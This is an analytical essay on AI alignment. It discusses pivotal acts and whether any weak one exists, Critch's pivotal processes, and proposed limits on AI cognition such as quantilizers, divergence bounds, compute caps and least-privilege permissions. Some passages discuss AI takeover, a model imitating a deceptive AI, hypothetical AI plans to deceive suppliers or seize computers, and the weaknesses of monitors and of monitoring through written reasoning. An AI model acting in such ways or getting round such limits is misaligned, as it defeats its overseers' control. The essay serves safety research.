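According to point 7, no act escapes this dilemma. For example, having GPT-4 make scientifically literate arguments on Twitter might improve public debate but would not stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

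He draws an inference from the fact that nobody has named a weak act, but he also argues that the people who would have to be stopped do not want to be, and are about as capable as those who want to stop them, which is why nobody has solved the problem already. The AI therefore has to do something that its makers could not do and were not close to working out. He concludes that a system with that much power over the world cannot be too weak to do harm.

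Yudkowsky's last step also requires that the abilities needed to defeat determined opponents in the open world be useful for doing harm in general. Superhuman ability alone is not enough, since a chess program finds moves that no human would and is not dangerous. The extra premise is plausible for the GPU example. It is less clear for an act that consists mostly of invention, such as developing a brain scanner, although he would reply that the molecular machines it requires are dangerous enough.

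In his story about the aliens, a narrow theorem prover could have saved everyone, which shows that the claim is about the actual world and not a matter of logic. The actual world may offer no such opportunity, but people can find this out only by examining particular acts.

"We cannot do it now" can also mean several things. People may lack the insight, but they may instead lack enough skilled workers or enough time. If the obstacle is the amount of work, a large number of AIs no cleverer than ordinary engineers might be sufficient, and each would be less dangerous than the single brilliant system that Yudkowsky describes. (Together they might not be passively safe.)

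The absence of a published weak act is stronger evidence that none exists if the search was thorough. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone searched, that a weak act exists, and *q* the probability that, if one exists, someone would have found and published it. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that one exists falls to *p*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *pq*). If *p* is 0.3, it falls to 0.18 when *q* is 0.5 and to 0.04 when *q* is 0.9. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how thorough the search was.

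Yudkowsky says people did look for a weak pivotal act. But he won't name his own preferred act because it would cause outrage, and others might be holding back for the same reason, so the lack of a published example is little evidence against acts that would alarm the public. It is better evidence against a weak act that most people would welcome, because anyone who found one would have good reason to publish it. The search also took place before 2022, so nobody could examine in detail what later systems would be able to do.

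### Limited systems and how agent-like they must be

Christiano disputes the claim on engineering grounds. He finds it entirely plausible that many kinds of limited system could greatly speed up research and development, and thinks Yudkowsky has little basis for his claims about what different kinds of system can and cannot do. Christiano expects future AI to be able to do his own job as an alignment researcher, as well as the jobs of people who make AI more capable. If so, no single system would need the minimum capability required for a pivotal act.

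Another participant asked Christiano for a tool that would help alignment more than it helped the builders of dangerous AI. He answered that his position didn't require one. It would be enough for AI to speed up protective work as much as dangerous work, since what matters is how much thinking people and AIs do before a danger arrives, however few calendar years that takes. This is persuasive if defence is about as easy as attack. But if one successful attack can kill everyone and the defenders have to stop them all, equal acceleration does not improve the defenders' position. Christiano expects states to respond by restricting access to particular technologies and making society more robust to them, so the disagreement is partly about how well states will do this.

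Ngo asked a different question about the floor, which was how agent-like the first AI able to do each task would be. By "agent-like" he meant, roughly, comparatively good at tasks such as taking over the world. Proving that a highly intelligent agent would be dangerous when given some task does not answer his question, because such an agent would be dangerous when given almost any task.

Ngo illustrated the point with human history. Humans came to dominate the planet before proving the Riemann Hypothesis, because evolution had directed their intelligence more towards building civilisations than towards mathematics. Training might instead produce an AI that is far better at science than at gaining power. A reader objected that people may not have been very interested in the Riemann Hypothesis, and that a fair comparison would imagine a history in which proving it was humanity's main goal.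 Ngo accepted that his argument fails above some level of ability, where a system could take over fairly easily even if that were not what it did best.

The disagreement with Yudkowsky is about whether a pivotal task lies below that level. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that an Einstein-level AI scientist would be easier to build than an AI equally good at taking over the world. But he thinks anyone who does not understand what the two skills have in common will overestimate how far developers can push one without getting the other. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* describes a stronger view, which it attributes to Yudkowsky, Soares and the researcher John Wentworth. It holds that nobody can make an AGI non-agentic, or reliably cripple it in one domain, without ruining it altogether. If that is literally true, developers could leave out very little of the knowledge in the last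 column of the table and still have an AGI.

Part of Ngo's evidence in 2021 was GPT-3, which could do some reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) say that leading AI companies now increasingly focus on general agents that plan and pursue goals across almost all the tasks people can do, and warn that unchecked agency could lead to an irreversible loss of human control. Ngo was asking what a task requires, so this trend does not refute him, but it means that the first AI able to do a pivotal task may be an agent simply because its developer wanted to sell one.

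A developer could also lower the capability floor by dividing up the act. In MIRI's picture of a sensible project using a barely aligned AI, people split the job into as many concrete, checkable pieces as they can and build the weakest possible system for each. To copy a strawberry, for example, they might first work out which problems in nanotechnology remain open and how to separate them into modules. The floor would then be the capability needed for the hardest piece, provided that people could fit the pieces together themselves. Dividing the job takes time, and there may be parts that nobody understands well enough at the outset to divide. Both limits matter a great deal for a pivotal act.

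### Critch's pivotal process

Critch accepts Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists, but draws the opposite conclusion from it. He argues that if any single act powerful enough to be pivotal is also unsafe, people should not advocate that one laboratory attempt it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he distinguishes the outcome from the way of reaching it. He uses "pivotal process" to mean many institutions each bringing about part of a large change.

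Critch's example is an "AI immune system", which would combine a much more secure internet with a network of non-nuclear devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI agents. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a process if several states and companies separately designed the devices and installed them in their own jurisdictions. Critch leaves open whether it would be enough to make humanity safe, and he does not predict that the necessary cooperation will happen.

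Critch thinks the process would be safer because the world would change piece by piece, and easier because nobody would have to hide or defend a plan to change everything alone. A lab that intended to burn its rivals' GPUs would frighten them into racing to carry out their own act first. It would also have to employ people willing to violate property laws and national borders. Critch remarks that its chief executive might reasonably worry that one of these employees would leave with the AI on a thumb drive and use it against the company.

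Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would control the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Another reader thought software complex enough to detect rogue AI would also be complex enough for a superhuman hacker to break into. An engineer described how to make simple systems very hard to attack, using code that nobody can modify and several computers that check one another. But the engineer could not say whether this would help, because nobody had specified what the detector would look for.

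A process could lower the capability floor, because Yudkowsky's argument for a high floor depends on opponents who resist. If governments agree to install the devices, no AI has to outwit or overpower them, and its task is only technical. It would still be difficult to deal with countries that refuse and to build a reliable detector, which is as hard for ten institutions as for one. The result would also resemble the world government with monitoring powers that Arbital classed as borderline. *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* objects to the assumption that a pivotal act has to mean taking over the world, and suggests one, called "Omniscient ML Researchers", that would not need a monolithic control structure.

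### How much time a successful act buys

Every candidate pivotal act so far is supposed to give humanity time. Thomas Cederborg, who also writes on LessWrong, argues that stopping all rival projects might not give us much, because rivals are only one source of urgency. He calls the other sources internal time pressure, because they would remain among the people who control the outcome even after every rival was gone.

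In one of his scenarios, Dave launches an AI that permanently shuts down all competing projects. It also guarantees that later designers will hit whatever alignment target they choose, meaning the values or procedure they want a future sovereign AI to follow. Without Dave's AI, some other AI would almost certainly have killed everyone, so the launch qualifies as a pivotal act. But internal pressure forces people to launch a sovereign soon afterwards, and one of the proposed targets has an unnoticed flaw. If that target wins the political contest, the resulting AI gives people long and pleasant lives while gently persuading them to let humanity die out over a few dozen generations.

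Wentworth objected to Cederborg's use of the term, saying that a pivotal act must buy ample time. Another reader pointed to Arbital's definition, which also covers acts that drastically raise the probability of success. One example would be an AI uploading researchers, who might still fail to solve alignment. Cederborg changed his title anyway, because he had not meant to imply that shutting down the rivals was good. He thought a shutdown could make it easier for someone to carry out a plan with an outcome worse than extinction.

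The scenario assumes severe internal pressure but does not show how likely such pressure is. If the pressure were mild, people could take as long as they needed to examine their targets. Soares advises giving the first AGI systems simple, limited goals that end the acute risk period, and then handing the future to some process that can reliably work out what to aim for. Cederborg worries that people may have to complete this handover before they understand the options.

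Minimality makes Cederborg's problem worse because Dave's AI cannot warn anyone about the flawed alignment target. Dave built it to do only what its carefully chosen tasks required, and he prevented it from discussing alignment targets to avoid accidental influence. A developer could add the ability to discuss them, but the AI would then need to reason about human values, which many of the safer candidate acts don't require. Cederborg proposes that people start analysing alignment targets now, before anyone has a system that could carry out the act.

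## What quantity a limit on cognition would measure

The condition *H* < *F* ≤ *A* treats capability as a number, and developers would need some such number to apply the minimality principle. They could measure how improbable the AI's results are, how far its plans depart from human ones, how much computation it uses, or several other things.

A limit on cognition must use a quantity that developers can measure before the system does anything irreversible. That quantity must rise and fall with the danger, and a limit strict enough to keep the danger low must still leave the pivotal act possible.

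The limit will also be hard to maintain, whatever quantity it measures. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky points out that more material and cognitive power is useful for almost any goal. An AI would therefore find reasons to increase its power in many parts of its work, and its designers would presumably have to prevent this in every one.

### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed to measure how small a target a system hits. The calculation needs an order of preference over outcomes and a way of counting the outcomes that were possible. One counts the outcomes at least as good as the one the system achieved, divides by the total, and takes a logarithm:

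optimisation power in bits = −log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)

A system that achieves the second best of eight outcomes has hit a target containing 2/8 of them, which is 2 bits of optimisation. Each additional bit halves the target, so one in a million is about 20 bits and one in a trillion is about 40. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the measure replaces the fraction with the probability of doing at least as well without any optimisation.

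A developer could cap this quantity by limiting how many plans the AI compares. Choosing the best of 1,024 randomly drawn plans, for example, amounts to about 10 bits.

Bits are a poor guide to danger. Yudkowsky himself imagines a switch, whose current setting is unknown, that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing the switch into either position takes one bit. Typing a particular 100-letter sentence takes about 470 bits if the alternatives are random strings from a 26-letter alphabet. A cap of 100 bits would therefore prevent an AI from typing the sentence but still let it set the switch to destroy the world.

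The figure for the sentence would be much lower if the alternatives were ordinary English sentences, so the result depends heavily on the starting distribution. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed measures, assumes that such a distribution exists. One reader objected that finding it is the entire problem. Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and the measure can reflect this only if someone knows how likely a taco is in each place.

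The same reader imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. They are equally easy to press, but pressing the first counts as vastly more optimisation. The measure depends only on the result, so an AI that remembers a solution gets the same score as one that searches every domain for it, although the minimality principle is supposed to limit the thinking.

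The review also considered a measure that accounts for how much better one outcome is than another. This was the share of expected utility, with the worst outcome set to zero utility, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. But adding an imaginary terrible outcome with zero probability can make the measure arbitrarily low, and the review found no satisfactory replacement.

Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for the vast majority of real problems, and he treats it as an ideal standard. It is still useful for describing how unusual a successful plan has to be, and the best-developed proposal for a limit builds on this idea.

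### Distance from a trusted way of acting

An AI that stops at the first good-enough plan may still choose a terrible one, as the broomstick does when it floods the workshop to fill the cauldron. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a form of mild optimisation that also takes into account how ordinary a plan is. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her design, which she called a quantilizer and presented at a workshop in 2016. It works as follows:

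1. The designers supply a trusted distribution of plans, for example plans weighted by how likely a human is to carry them out.
2. The AI ranks these plans by how well it expects them to achieve its goal.
3. It keeps only the best fraction *q*.
4. It picks one of the remaining plans at random, with the same relative weights as before.

With *q* = 1, the AI imitates the trusted distribution. As *q* approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring plan in the distribution. Suppose someone asks for lower cancer rates, and one plan would achieve them by giving people another fatal disease. That plan may score highly if the designers specified the goal badly, but humans would almost never carry it out, so a quantilizer with a moderate *q* is unlikely to choose it.

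*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely to be safe, but a search for the most extreme apple by some faulty standard might find the rotten one. The designers do not need to trust any individual plan, as long as bad ones are rare enough.

The safety guarantee follows from the third step. When the AI discards everything outside the top fraction *q*, the probabilities of the remaining plans grow by a factor of 1/*q*, so no plan becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states this as a lemma. If *D*(*a*) is the trusted probability of plan *a*, and *Q*(*a*) is the quantilizer's, then

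*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q*

Multiplying both sides by each plan's harm and summing over all plans gives Taylor's bound. The expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of a plan drawn from the trusted distribution. Taylor also proved that no other rule can achieve more of the stated goal while giving the same guarantee against unknown harms.

The bound assumes that unmeasured effects are harmful or neutral. Suppose half of the trusted plans do 10 units of hidden good and the other half do 10 units of hidden harm, so the average is zero. A quantilizer with *q* = ½ might keep only the harmful half. Its expected harm would then be 10, even though the bound, which is twice the average harm, would be zero. Carey shows that a guarantee still holds if hidden benefits have a known upper limit, but it weakens as that limit rises. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation has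 any guarantee.

Carey also ran experiments in three simulated environments, each with a reward that differed from what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, so a system trained to maximise the reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers learned from human demonstrations that scored well on the flawed reward. They beat the maximising system in all three environments. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two.

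Only one of the three tasks, a pinball game, met the conditions of the guarantee, and quantilization did not do best there. The experiments also involved very little selection, since even *q* = 0.01 amounts to less than 7 bits.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, analysed a version for agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. Their agent visits every state, then settles in one chosen at random from those with high observed reward. It will probably settle in a good state if high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. This is reasonable in a small simulation, but an AI strong enough for a pivotal act could not safely visit every state, because some would be fatal.

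### The bound applied to a pivotal act

Suppose a plan from the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. The table shows how the guarantee weakens as the quantilizer becomes more selective.

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Selection in bits | Highest possible chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3.3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 1 in 10 |
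| 1 in a million | 20 | 1 (no guarantee) |
| 1 in a billion | 30 | 1,000 (no guarantee) |

If only one trusted plan in a billion would achieve the pivotal act, the quantilizer needs about 30 bits of selection to find it reliably. The bound on the probability of catastrophe is then 1,000, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. The developers would lose the guarantee that made the design attractive, though the plan would not necessarily be catastrophic, since the bound covers the worst case, in which every catastrophic plan also scores well.

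A safer trusted distribution could restore a guarantee. Each plan drawn from it would need at most a one in 100 billion chance of causing a catastrophe to keep the overall chance below 1% at 30 bits. Nobody could confirm this by trial, because 95% confidence would require observing about 300 billion plans without a catastrophe.

One in a billion is only an illustration, but pivotal acts are an especially bad case for this method. If people could already do the act, nobody would need the AI, so successful plans must be rare in any trusted distribution based on what people do. They may even have zero probability in it, in which case a quantilizer would never choose them.

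A developer might therefore look for a distribution that contains better plans. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests training a language model on human text and asking it to write as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. To get better plans, the developer could ask it to write as an extremely capable good person. But the model might imitate someone who mistakenly believes he is good, and if developers select harder for impressive answers, it might imitate a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant human. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model roughly in proportion to how much more powerful it is.

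The method also takes a lot of computation. The simplest way to keep the best thousandth of a model's plans is to generate about a thousand and choose the top one, so 10 bits take about 1,000 attempts and 30 bits take about a billion. Jermyn doubts that this can compete with training a bigger model for longer. One reader replied that it might be possible to train a second model to imitate the selected answers, which would avoid the need for so many attempts every time. The same reader cautioned that the trusted distribution might not be safe to begin with.

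Another reader suggested feeding the model's better answers back into its training, so that its idea of a fairly good biologist would gradually improve. Each round could then stay close to the previous one, but the changes would multiply across rounds. If each of ten rounds allows a plan to become eight times as likely, or 3 bits, together they allow a factor of about a billion, or 30 bits. Jermyn thought this approach was better than asking directly for a superhuman answer, but found it plausible that a continuous path leads from an average human to a very dangerous system.

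Dividing the act into pieces, as MIRI recommends in its picture of a sensible project, would help more. Suppose that people can split the act into three parts, and that for each part, one trusted proposal in a thousand solves it. Three selections at *q* = 1/1,000 again add up to 30 bits. But if each trusted proposal carries a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe by itself, the total risk is at most 3 in 1,000, whereas the risk from the undivided act had no useful bound.

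This arithmetic doesn't count harm from combining the pieces. A particular set of three proposals could still be up to a billion times more likely than under the trusted distribution, and three harmless components could together make a weapon. People would have to check how the pieces fit together before ordering the next one. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where many choices add up, and when typical actions tend to have extremely good or bad results.

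She also proposed a "targeted-impact" version, which would have a low impact only in a restricted domain. This would suit a pivotal act, which has to change the world a great deal in one respect. Jermyn could not see where the extra safety came from.

A quantilizer could also create an AI that is not limited at all. MIRI argued that quantilizers have some protection against this, because handing the decision to a maximiser would be a bizarre plan under a normal trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* is less optimistic, because a quantilizer that builds or modifies an agent has no special reason to give it the same limit. These views can both be right, since the protection is reasonable for an AI that designs machines but poor for one that does alignment research, where building new AI systems is ordinary work.

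The people in charge may also be tempted to weaken the limit. If the system keeps failing, they can lower *q*, and its performance will seem to improve until it fails, possibly without warning. Nobody yet knows how to build a quantilizer at the required scale. A writer for the research organisation Forethought calls how to train one an open problem, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the design as more a theoretical tool than a practical one.

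### Limits on average divergence

A quantilizer limits how much likelier any individual plan can become. Developers of language models more often limit an average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio of a plan's probability under the new system to its probability under the trusted distribution, averaged over the plans the new system chooses. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

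For a system that draws *n* plans and keeps the best, the divergence has a simple formula. If a plan is better than a fraction *u* of the trusted plans, then all the other *n* − 1 draws must score lower for the system to choose it. Its probability changes by a factor of *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of this factor is

divergence = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This formula is exact when no two plans tie and an upper bound otherwise. It gives 0.19 nats for the better of two plans and about 5.9 nats, or 8.5 bits, for the best of 1,000. The factor *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds *n*, so taking the best of *n* has the same harm bound as a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n*.

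Other systems with the same average divergence may have no such bound. Suppose a catastrophic plan has a trusted probability of 10⁻³⁰, and training raises it to 10⁻³ while leaving the relative probabilities of all other plans unchanged. The divergence is only about 0.06 nats, less than a third of what it takes to choose the better of two plans. The catastrophic plan has become 10²⁷ times as likely, but the average stays low because the system still rarely chooses it.

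If the plan earned an enormous score by mistake, that score would push training to do this. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies when such mistakes make optimisation counterproductive. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The paper proves that the law's effect depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the true goal. If very large gaps are not rare enough, pursuing the measure can damage the goal.

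To see why the tail matters, suppose that most plans deserve a score between 0 and 10, but that the scoring system overrates one plan in a million by 1,000 points. Picking the best of ten plans will usually get the developer a better plan, because only about one such search in 100,000 will include an overrated one. A search of ten million plans will almost certainly include one, and the developer will pick it because of the scoring error, not because it is a good plan.

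A limit on average divergence may be adequate if the probability of an error falls quickly enough as its size grows. Otherwise, even a very small average divergence can permit disaster. A developer would need to know how quickly the probability falls before setting the limit, but large errors are so rare that ordinary testing is unlikely to find them.

### Training and running compute

Compute, the number of calculations a system performs, is much easier to measure. Developers know roughly how much they will use before training begins, and chips can in principle record it. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes hard caps on the compute used to train systems, to stop them from becoming too powerful, and on the compute used to run them, to stop them from working too fast. Governments would enforce the caps by law and through security features built into the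 chips. Aguirre thinks this is feasible because only a few companies make specialised AI hardware.

However, compute has little to do with what a system thinks about. The same amount could train a model to predict the weather or to break into computers. A cap on compute might also rule out one of the safer pivotal acts. Fifty uploaded researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed would do 500,000 years of work per calendar year, and running them could easily take more compute than a limit meant for dangerous AI would allow.

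A fixed cap also loosens as methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halves every *h* months, then after *t* months the same cap allows capabilities that would have taken 2^(*t*/*h*) times as much compute at the start. After three years, the cap is 8 times looser if the halving time is one year, about 23 times looser if it is eight months, and 64 times looser if it is six months. These halving times are assumptions chosen to show how sensitive the result is, and progress may well be uneven across tasks.

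To keep the cap equally strict, regulators would have to lower it at the same rate, and each reduction would ban previously legal systems. They would also have to estimate the rate correctly, including the effect of methods that laboratories keep secret. Compute caps are therefore better suited to short emergencies than to long-term use, which may be enough if the cap only has to last until someone completes a pivotal act.

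### One model with two scores

Developers could avoid part of this decay by limiting what a system can do instead of the resources used to train it. They would test the system and refuse to use it if it scored above some level. But the score would depend on the whole system, including the harness (the software that manages a model's memory and connects it to its surroundings).

Suppose a model solves 60% of the tasks in a test with a standard harness. With another harness that manages the model's memory better, it solves 95% without any further training.

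If a regulator had set a limit of 70% and tested only with the standard harness, the model would have passed, and changing the software would then have taken it far over the limit. The change would not have counted toward a cap on training compute, because the model was the same.

These figures are invented, and a different harness might make little difference to some abilities. But developers cannot assume this, so they should apply any capability limit to the model together with its harness, tools and number of copies, and retest whenever one of these changes. A developer who wants a safety margin has to estimate the best score anyone could get from the model, which is harder than measuring its current score.

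### Task length

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon refers to the human's working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish such a task in minutes.

A limit on the time horizon is easy to understand, and it would not loosen as training methods improve, because it refers to ability directly. But the 50% success standard suits forecasts better than safety. A system that succeeds at some longer harmful task only 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, if the attempts are independent and a failure does not stop it from trying again.

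The length of a task is also only loosely related to its danger. Translating a long novel takes a human months and harms nobody, while someone who already has the password could shut down a power station in a minute. An AI can also complete a long task as a series of short ones, so a limit on the length of each task needs a further limit on how the AI may chain tasks together.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing set of tasks. Designing a brain scanner would take people years, if they could do it at all, so developers could use this measure for a pivotal act only if they could divide the work into pieces of a day or so.

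Arbital recommends giving a task-directed AGI bounded tasks. These limit how much the AI does, but it would still have its full ability if someone gave it a larger task. A time horizon instead limits how much the AI can do.

### Range of domains

A developer could also count the subjects in which the system is competent. The cap would be a list of permitted subjects, and the training data or the AI's search would cover only those. This fits the idea of least cognition well, and for several candidate pivotal acts one can say roughly which subjects the AI needs.

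The number of subjects a system knows matters much less than which ones. Drexler's ideal translator would know something about nearly everything and still only translate. A system that knows only molecular engineering has a very narrow range, yet Yudkowsky calls this domain lethally dangerous. The count also depends on how one draws the boundaries, since biology could be one subject or a hundred.

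Developers would then have to build these boundaries into the AI, even though a general intelligence has no separate module for each subject. Yudkowsky criticises a popular suggestion that they could limit an AI's ambition by removing its "drive" or "emotion". People who suggest this are presumably picturing a human mind, but an AI may choose actions by expected utility and have no such part to remove. Yudkowsky argues that developers need to understand which abilities separate naturally in the actual system to know which limits are easy. Researchers would have to test whether abilities separate in present models.

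### Number of dangerous operations

In his entry on the minimality principle, Yudkowsky comes closest to specifying a quantity when he calls for the fewest possible instances of any dangerous but necessary kind of thought. This measure counts how often such thinking occurs, so a system that searches across all domains twice in a project does better than one that does so 2,000 times, even if the two are equally capable.

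If each such search independently has a probability *p* of leading to catastrophe, *n* searches have a total risk of 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 10,000, the total risk is about 9.5% for a thousand searches and about 0.1% for ten. With fewer searches, the operators can also spend more time deciding whether to permit each one and checking its results.

The calculation assumes that all searches are alike. If developers limit only the number of searches, the system could use one enormous search in place of a thousand small ones, and *p* would be much higher. So they would have to limit the size of each search as well, which brings back the problem of how to measure that size. They also have to know in advance which kinds of thought are dangerous.

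Counting also requires operations that people can see. In a conventional program, a search across domains could be a separate function that writes to a log every time it runs. A neural network learns its own methods during training, and may combine knowledge from many domains in every step, with no separate operation to count. Developers can count its calls to outside tools, but a dangerous idea may arise between calls. So this measure describes the danger well but suits a design that nobody currently uses for the most capable systems.

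### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre avoids a single scale and describes AGI as a combination of three properties:

- autonomy, the ability to act independently;
- generality, a broad scope and the ability to adapt;
- intelligence, competence at cognitive tasks.

Full AGI has autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the level of the most capable humans. Aguirre argues that this combination makes humans effective and would allow AI to replace them. He therefore wants developers to build "Tool AI", which can be very strong as long as it does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Developers who combine all three would face strict liability for any harm, and safe harbours from this liability would encourage developers to build more limited systems.

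A developer could therefore comply by building, for example, a superhuman chemist that works only on chemistry and waits for instructions, or a broad assistant of ordinary ability. The minimality principle would be stricter, because it asks developers to reduce all three properties as far as the pivotal act permits, even those already below a threshold.

The three properties measure danger better than compute does, but they miss some cases. A molecular engineering AI with no autonomy and little generality could still design something lethal for whoever directs it, or make a fatal mistake that its operators fail to notice. Autonomy is also easy to add later. A user can let a tool run without supervision, and a new harness can let it work alone for longer. A developer who relies on low autonomy for safety therefore needs to control both what the model learns and how people use the system.

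Aguirre wants governments to prevent AGI, and expects AI tools to help people govern whatever powerful AI does exist. He isn't trying to make a pivotal act possible, and his plan is closer to Critch's process of many institutions. His limits might still allow an act such as developing a brain scanner if humans supplied the autonomy and breadth. They would be poorly suited to releasing machines that must find and melt GPUs all over the world, because those machines would need direction faster than people can give it.

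### How the candidates compare

The table applies the three tests to each quantity. Its judgements follow from the arguments above. No experiment has compared these limits on a task resembling a pivotal act.

| Quantity | Can developers measure it beforehand? | Does it track danger? | Does a safe limit leave the act possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | Only in simple problems | Poorly | Unclear, because it depends on the starting distribution |
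| Selection from trusted plans (1/*q*) | Yes, but not the harm of the trusted plans | Yes, if the trusted plans are safe enough | Probably not in one step |
| Average divergence | Yes, by sampling | Not if large errors are too common | Probably not in one step |
| Compute | Yes | Loosely, and less each year | For some acts |
| Task length | Up to about 16 hours | Partly | Only if people can divide the act |
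| Range of domains | Roughly | Only if the list leaves out the right domains | For some acts |
| Dangerous operations | Only in a system with visible operations | Yes, if people recognise them and limit their size | Yes, in principle |
| Autonomy, generality and intelligence | Roughly, and only for the whole system | Fairly well, except in narrow lethal domains | For acts in which people can do the rest |

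No candidate clearly passes all three tests. Compute is the easiest to measure, but measuring it reveals little about what the system is thinking. The number of dangerous operations is closest to what Yudkowsky meant, but developers cannot count such operations in a neural network. A project would probably have to combine several limits, such as a compute cap that holds for a year or two, a short list of domains, and small pieces of work that people check one at a time. It would still have to judge which thoughts are dangerous, because none of these quantities determines that.

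## What the principle of least privilege contributes

Computer engineers have a rule for limiting programs, although they too have no number for how dangerous a program is. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), listed eight principles for designing the parts of a computer that control who may use what. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A privilege is permission to do something, such as reading a file or sending data over a network. Universities still teach the principle, sometimes from the original page, as Levchenko did in *Principles* (2017), a computer security lecture.

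Saltzer and Schroeder gave three reasons for the principle of least privilege. A program with few privileges can do little damage when it goes wrong. If few programs hold a privilege, they have few ways to interfere with each other. And if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to check.

A program that copies a laptop's files to an external disk every night has to read the files and write to the disk, but it doesn't have to change the originals or use the internet. Suppose a programming mistake makes it delete some of the originals after copying them. If the program has full rights, the owner loses those originals. If it has only the rights it needs, the operating system refuses the deletion, and the error message reveals the mistake.

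The other two reasons apply to the same laptop. If forty programs can change the files, 780 pairs of programs could overwrite each other's work. Allowing only three programs to change them reduces that to three pairs, and when a file goes missing, the owner has three programs to investigate instead of forty.

The backup program still has one very large privilege, because it has to read everything to do its job. Least privilege removes the permissions a job doesn't need, but it doesn't make the remaining ones less dangerous. The minimality principle has the same limitation when a pivotal act requires a dangerous ability.

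### Applying the rule to AI

A permission system has four parts: a subject that acts, a resource it acts on, a permission that links the two, and an enforcer that blocks any action without a permission. The table shows what these parts would be for the backup program, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks), and the kind of AGI Yudkowsky suggests in his entry on the minimality principle.

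| Part | Nightly backup | AI agent | Yudkowsky's limited AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The backup program | The agent, or a sub-agent with part of its task | A process inside the AI that looks for ways to reach a goal |
| Resource | Files, disks, the network | Tools, data, accounts | The domains of knowledge a search can draw on |
| Permission | Read or write certain files | Use a certain tool in a certain way | Search one domain, or all of them |
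| Enforcer | The operating system | Software that checks each use of a tool | The programmers, if the design lets them see each search |

In computer security, a "capability" is a kind of permission, an unforgeable token that a program must hold to use an object such as a file. In the minimality principle, the word means an ability, such as being able to think about chemistry, which an AI can do without permission.

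Suppose an AI built to Yudkowsky's design is developing a brain scanner and one of the parts overheats. It would normally search only materials science for a better coolant. If it found none, a search for strategies from any domain might turn up a useful trick from biology. But it could also turn up plans to deceive a supplier into selling a banned chemical, or to take over another laboratory's computers for more simulations. The AI would therefore need the programmers' approval for the wider search, and they would check the results before it used them.

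This arrangement follows another of the 1975 principles, that access should be forbidden unless someone has granted it. People notice when a system wrongly refuses access, because something stops working, but they may not notice when it wrongly allows access. Saltzer and Schroeder called a rule that makes a person judge whether access is needed a "prescript". They recommended locks with two keys held by different people, so that no single mistake or deception could open them. Yudkowsky's two checks would similarly be stronger if one person approved the search and another examined the results.

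The checks depend on people being willing to refuse. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission requests. Most of these requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that the users were careless. But people who approve nearly everything are likely to stop reading the requests closely. Keeping dangerous searches rare, as Yudkowsky advises, would reduce that risk.

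### Where the comparison breaks down

Least privilege works only if the enforcer checks every access to every object, which Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. An operating system can do this because programs can open files only through it, so it can check the permission each time and either open the file or refuse.

No component does this for the thoughts of a neural network. A language model produces each word by passing numbers through largely the same layers of weights, whether the subject is cooking or nerve gas. It never sends a request for its knowledge of chemistry that another program could refuse. Developers can read the reasoning that some models write out before they answer, but that reasoning may omit part of what led to the answer. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is better aligned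 overall but harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions. The enforcer in the last column of the table therefore exists only for a design in which searches are separate, visible operations.

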